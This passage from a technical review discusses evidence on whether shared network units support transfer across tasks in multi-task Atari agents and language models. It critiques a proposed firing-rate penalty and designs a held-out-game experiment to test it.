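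They then tested the full design, ScaleZero, on 26 games. The scores below are relative to human performance.

| Agent | Networks | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniZero, one game per network | 26 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| UniZero, fully shared | 1 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| ScaleZero, with experts | 1 | 0.39 | 0.16 |

The equal medians suggest that the experts helped a lot in some games but little in the typical game. ScaleZero also has a different image encoder, although changing the encoder alone made no significant difference on the eight games.

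Pu and colleagues explain the benefit by a reduction in conflict between the tasks' gradients. Once each task has settled on its experts, they estimate an approximate upper limit on the conflict between two tasks:

conflict ≤ G·U/(ab)

Here a and b are the numbers of experts the two tasks use, U is the number they have in common, and G is the largest conflict on any one expert. For two tasks with two experts each, the limit is G/2 if they share both, G/4 if they share one and zero if they share none. ScaleZero shows that reducing the sharing in some layers can raise scores, but not that a network can do without sharing, because it still shares its other layers.

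An agent may also transfer well even if its network represents tasks very differently. Obando-Ceron and colleagues plotted their agent's internal features in two dimensions and found well-separated clusters for different tasks. The same kind of agent, trained on 200 tasks, transferred to 28 unseen ones better than Newt did. The same units can produce separate clusters by taking different values, so the clusters don't prove that the tasks use different units. The written instructions the agent receives for each task would also separate the tasks' features by themselves.

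### Does practice on some Atari games help with others?

Transfer between Atari games happens, but not reliably. *Actor-Mimic* (2015) reports that training on several games first saved up to 5 million frames of practice, or about four days of computing at the time, in each of Breakout, Star Gunner and Video Pinball. This pretraining helped a little at the start in Krull and Road Runner, had no significant benefit in Gopher and seemed to slow learning in Robotank. Robotank was the only first-person 3D game, so the network may have learned little from the earlier games that it could use there. Rusu and colleagues found that progressive networks helped in eight of 12 new games, while one of their baselines helped in only five.

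Two later experiments seem to contradict each other. *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (2022) pretrained networks on recorded play from 41 games, then fine-tuned them on five others, using 1 million steps from each. All five pretraining methods beat a network that learned the new game from scratch. But *Pretraining Representations for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that pretraining on groups of similar games worsened performance on most games and improved it only on Kangaroo, modestly.

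The baselines explain at least part of the difference. The 2022 experiment compared pretraining on other games with no pretraining. The 2021 experiment tested whether frames from similar games added anything to pretraining on 750,000 frames of the game the network would later play. Pretraining on other games can be better than none and still add little to pretraining on the game itself. The 2022 networks were also trained on far more games and data.

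These experiments show that an Atari network can learn something useful for a new game, but they don't relate the amount of transfer to the number of units the earlier games shared. It is also hard to tell what transferred. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) criticises early work for mixing up transfer of representation, such as a detector for enemies, with transfer of policy, such as a habit of moving and shooting. Its example is Space Invaders and Demon Attack, where both might help because the player in each game controls a ship at the bottom of the screen and shoots at enemies above. Sharma and colleagues claim that their network learns general features, so transfer of representation is the relevant kind for their claim.

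### Transfer to new tasks in recent agents

In one of the larger recent tests on unseen tasks, Obando-Ceron and colleagues compared their agent with Newt on 28 tasks. Before any practice on these tasks, their agent averaged 0.13 and Newt averaged 0.09. After 200,000 steps on each task, the scores were 0.62 and 0.55, and their agent was ahead on 17 of the 28. Both agents had already trained on 200 earlier tasks, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the 0.62 came from that training. Training a new copy of their agent from scratch for the same 200,000 steps on each task would show this.

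*Multitask Adaptation of World Model with Capabilities Retention* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines which old tasks help with which new ones. The researchers started with an agent trained on 70 simulated control tasks, whose behaviour on each task depends on a learned embedding that acts as a task label. For each of ten new tasks, the agent first moved at random for a short time. The researchers then found the old embedding that best predicted how the world responded, and a second one that best predicted rewards and future returns. The agent began learning the new task from these two embeddings.

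On the new tasks, the agent scored 73.4 ± 6.9 with this method and 67.4 ± 6.6 without it. The benefit is uncertain because there were only three runs and the ranges overlap so much. The agent without the method also kept all the weights it had learned on the 70 tasks, so the comparison doesn't measure how useful those shared weights were.

The choice of old tasks is more informative. For tasks that involved moving a simulated body, the method always selected old tasks with the same body. For example, the new "cheetah" running task started from an old cheetah task. Hopping with a one-legged robot remained difficult, and the agent had also been weak on the related hopping task among the original 70.

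This suggests that a new task benefits most from what the network learned on a closely related one, so a unit's firing count may not predict transfer well. A unit that fires only in Space Invaders has a count of one, which makes it task-specific within the training set. But it may help more with a new game like Demon Attack than a unit that fires in six games and responds only to something they all contain, such as the start of an episode.

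### Overlap and transfer in language models

The most direct evidence linking shared units to performance on other tasks comes from language models. Leng and Xiong (2024), in *Towards Understanding Multi-Task Learning (Generalization) of LLMs*, scored each neuron's relevance to a task as

R = |(∂L/∂ω)·ω|

where ω is the neuron's output and L is the model's loss, a measure of its error. The score estimates how much the loss would change if the output were zero, so it is a fast approximation to turning the neuron off. They called the top 10% of neurons for each task its task-specific neurons. Despite the name, the same neuron can be on the lists of several tasks.

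They checked the selection by switching these neurons off in a trained model and by training only these neurons in a model new to the tasks. The table gives average scores for Llama-2-7b, which has 7 billion parameters.

| Neurons | Switched off: classification | Switched off: generation | Only these trained: classification | Only these trained: generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7 | 45.6 | 53.3 | 19.8 |
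| Random, equal number | 84.8 | 42.3 | 54.8 | 22.5 |
| Task's top 10% | 76.0 | 32.0 | 83.2 | 37.0 |

This is convincing because training the selected neurons raised the classification average by 29.9 points, while training the same number of randomly chosen neurons raised it by 1.5.

To study transfer, Leng and Xiong trained the model on three tasks at a time, varied the proportion of neurons that could change, and tested it on six other tasks. As the proportion grew, the trained neurons overlapped more with those of the test tasks, and in most cases the test scores rose. However, larger sets overlap more by chance. Two random sets that each contain 10% of the neurons have about 10% of their members in common, and two that each contain 70% have about 70% in common. Leng and Xiong ran a control for the number of trained parameters and report that it supports their explanation.

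Training on classification tasks did not improve text generation at any share of neurons, and Leng and Xiong conclude that overlap is associated with transfer but does not guarantee it. Training more neurons could even harm the original tasks. Scores on these tasks peaked when 70% of the neurons could change for classification and 50% for generation. Leng and Xiong attribute the decline beyond those points to interference between the three tasks.

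They also compared the weights of the training task's neurons with those of the test task's neurons. The more similar the weights, the better the model did on the test task, with correlations from 0.79 to 0.97. Each correlation rests on only six models, three trained on classification and three on generation. If the generation models have both more similar weights and higher scores on generation tests, the correlation will be high even if similarity and score are unrelated within each group. Rank correlations, which are less sensitive to such clusters, were mostly lower, at 0.71 to 0.83.

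Overlap is also a limited predictor of transfer because it is the same in both directions, while transfer often isn't. *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) describes neurons that can shift a model from memorised answers to general ones. Neurons found on an addition task produced this shift on a different reasoning task in 65.9% of cases. Neurons found on the reasoning task produced it on addition in only 15.4% of cases, though this was still better than random neurons.

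Research on neurons specific to human languages is also mixed. *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* found that fine-tuning these neurons did not improve transfer. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) identifies neurons that move a model's internal state between regions for particular languages and a region of shared meaning. Some of these neurons serve several languages and others mainly one, and the model needs them for reasoning. If Atari networks work in a similar way, a unit specific to Seaquest might convert the appearance of that game's enemies into a signal that other games also use. Removing all the task-specific units would then cut off access to the shared features.

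A simple test can show whether related tasks share more of their neurons than unrelated tasks do. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) measures the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons on both tasks' lists divided by the number on either list. It compares the average overlap within a domain with the average between domains, then repeats the calculation 10,000 times with shuffled domain labels to estimate what would happen by chance. The same test on the 21-game Atari network could compare pairs of shooting games with other pairs, but it would not show whether learning one game helps with another.

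### Why sharing can be a disadvantage

*Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (Ravi, Musslick and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes between learning several tasks and performing several at once. Shared representations help with learning but interfere with simultaneous performance.

Their example is a simulated drone that receives a GPS location and a camera image, and can report either a position in the image or a type of object. This gives four tasks, one for each pairing of an input with an output. A network can encode each input once and use that code for both outputs, which speeds up learning because practice on one task improves the code for the other. But shared codes interfere when the drone has to turn the GPS location into a position and the image into an object type at the same time. Because both inputs and both outputs are active, the GPS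 code also affects the object type and the image code also affects the position. Separate codes for each of the four tasks prevent this, but the network takes longer to learn them.

Networks that practise one task at a time generally develop shared codes, while those that practise several at once develop separate ones. Every Atari agent, including the uniform-sampling agent, plays one game at a time, so we would expect all of them to share codes to some extent. Broad firing may therefore come partly from this way of training and need not be specific to active sampling. The faster learning in this work is also on tasks that the network is practising, which is different from transfer to a new task.

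### Training units to fire equally often

Sharma and colleagues suggest a way to make features more general in future work: adding a term to the training objective that forces each unit's average firing rate to be the same in every game. They don't give a formula. A natural version is the penalty

P = Σ_j Σ_i (f_ij − f̄_j)²

where f_ij is the firing fraction and f̄_j is the unit's average over the games. A unit that fires equally often in every game adds nothing to P.

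A unit with constant output satisfies this perfectly, as does one that never fires or one that fires equally often in every game for unrelated reasons. The network could bring the whole penalty to zero by keeping every output below 0.3, so that no unit fires in any game, and increasing the weights applied to those outputs. The agent might then play much as before.

Useful general features, on the other hand, could incur a large penalty. Suppose a unit correctly detects approaching threats in all six games. Threats are present on 40% of steps in three of the games and 10% in the other three, so the unit fires on 25% of steps on average and adds 6 × 0.15² = 0.135 to P. It could reduce this only by missing threats in the games where they are common or reporting false ones in the games where they are rare. Equal firing is the right goal only if the event a unit detects is equally common in every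 game.

P would also be hard to optimize directly. Firing depends on a threshold, so a small change in a unit's output usually leaves its firing fraction unchanged, and the gradient of P is zero almost everywhere. Training would need a smooth substitute, such as the average absolute output, but a unit with constant output could satisfy that too.

The penalty would also make firing plots useless as evidence, since the agent would have been trained to produce a particular kind of plot. The proposal is still worth testing by measuring whether agents trained with the penalty learn new games faster.

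### An experiment with a held-out game

Researchers could test whether firing predicts transfer by keeping different groups of units and measuring how well each group supports learning a new game. Agents trained on MT1 would be suitable because they have never played Phoenix, a shooting game similar to some of their training games, or Bowling, which is quite different. Using both would show whether any benefit depends on the new game being similar to a training game.

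1. Train at least five networks on MT1 from different random starting points.
2. Run the firing analysis on each network, using only the six training games. Leave out units whose output barely varies.
3. Form a general group from units that fire in all six games and a specific group from units that fire in one or two. Make the groups the same size.
4. Draw ten random groups of the same size from the remaining pool of varying units, including those in the other two groups.
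5. For each group, freeze the network and attach new policy and value outputs that read only the units in the group.
6. Train the new outputs on the held-out game for a fixed number of steps. Compare both the speed of learning and the final score.

Freezing the network prevents it from learning new features during the test, and new outputs remove the old policy, so any transfer must come from the representation. In the main version, the units outside the group should keep running inside the LSTM layer, because removing them would change the behaviour of the units under test. A second version could remove them, and a third could let the whole network continue learning, which is closer to how people would use it.

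Random groups are essential for comparison because any 40 units from a trained network may be enough to learn something about a new game. These groups should match the general group in how much their outputs vary, because general units fire in more games by definition and could do better simply by giving the new outputs a stronger signal. It would also help to test all 256 units, and 40 units from an untrained network with weights on a similar scale.

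The number of networks matters more than the number of random groups, since ten random groups from one network provide evidence about only that network. If general and random groups were equally good, the general group would still do better in every network by chance one time in eight with three networks, and one time in 32 with five.

| Result on the held-out games | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
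| General units beat random ones on both games | Broad firing helps to identify transferable features |
| General and random units do equally well | The firing count adds nothing to the prediction |
| Specific units do best on Phoenix but not on Bowling | Transfer depends on a close relative among the training games |
| No group beats the untrained network | The frozen LSTM features don't transfer to these games |

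The experiment would be feasible because it would take 2.9 billion steps, fewer than the 3.55 billion that Sharma and colleagues used to train a single type of agent on all seven task sets. Five networks at 300 million steps each take 1.5 billion. Running each network on two held-out games under 14 conditions takes 140 short runs, which add 1.4 billion steps at 10 million each.
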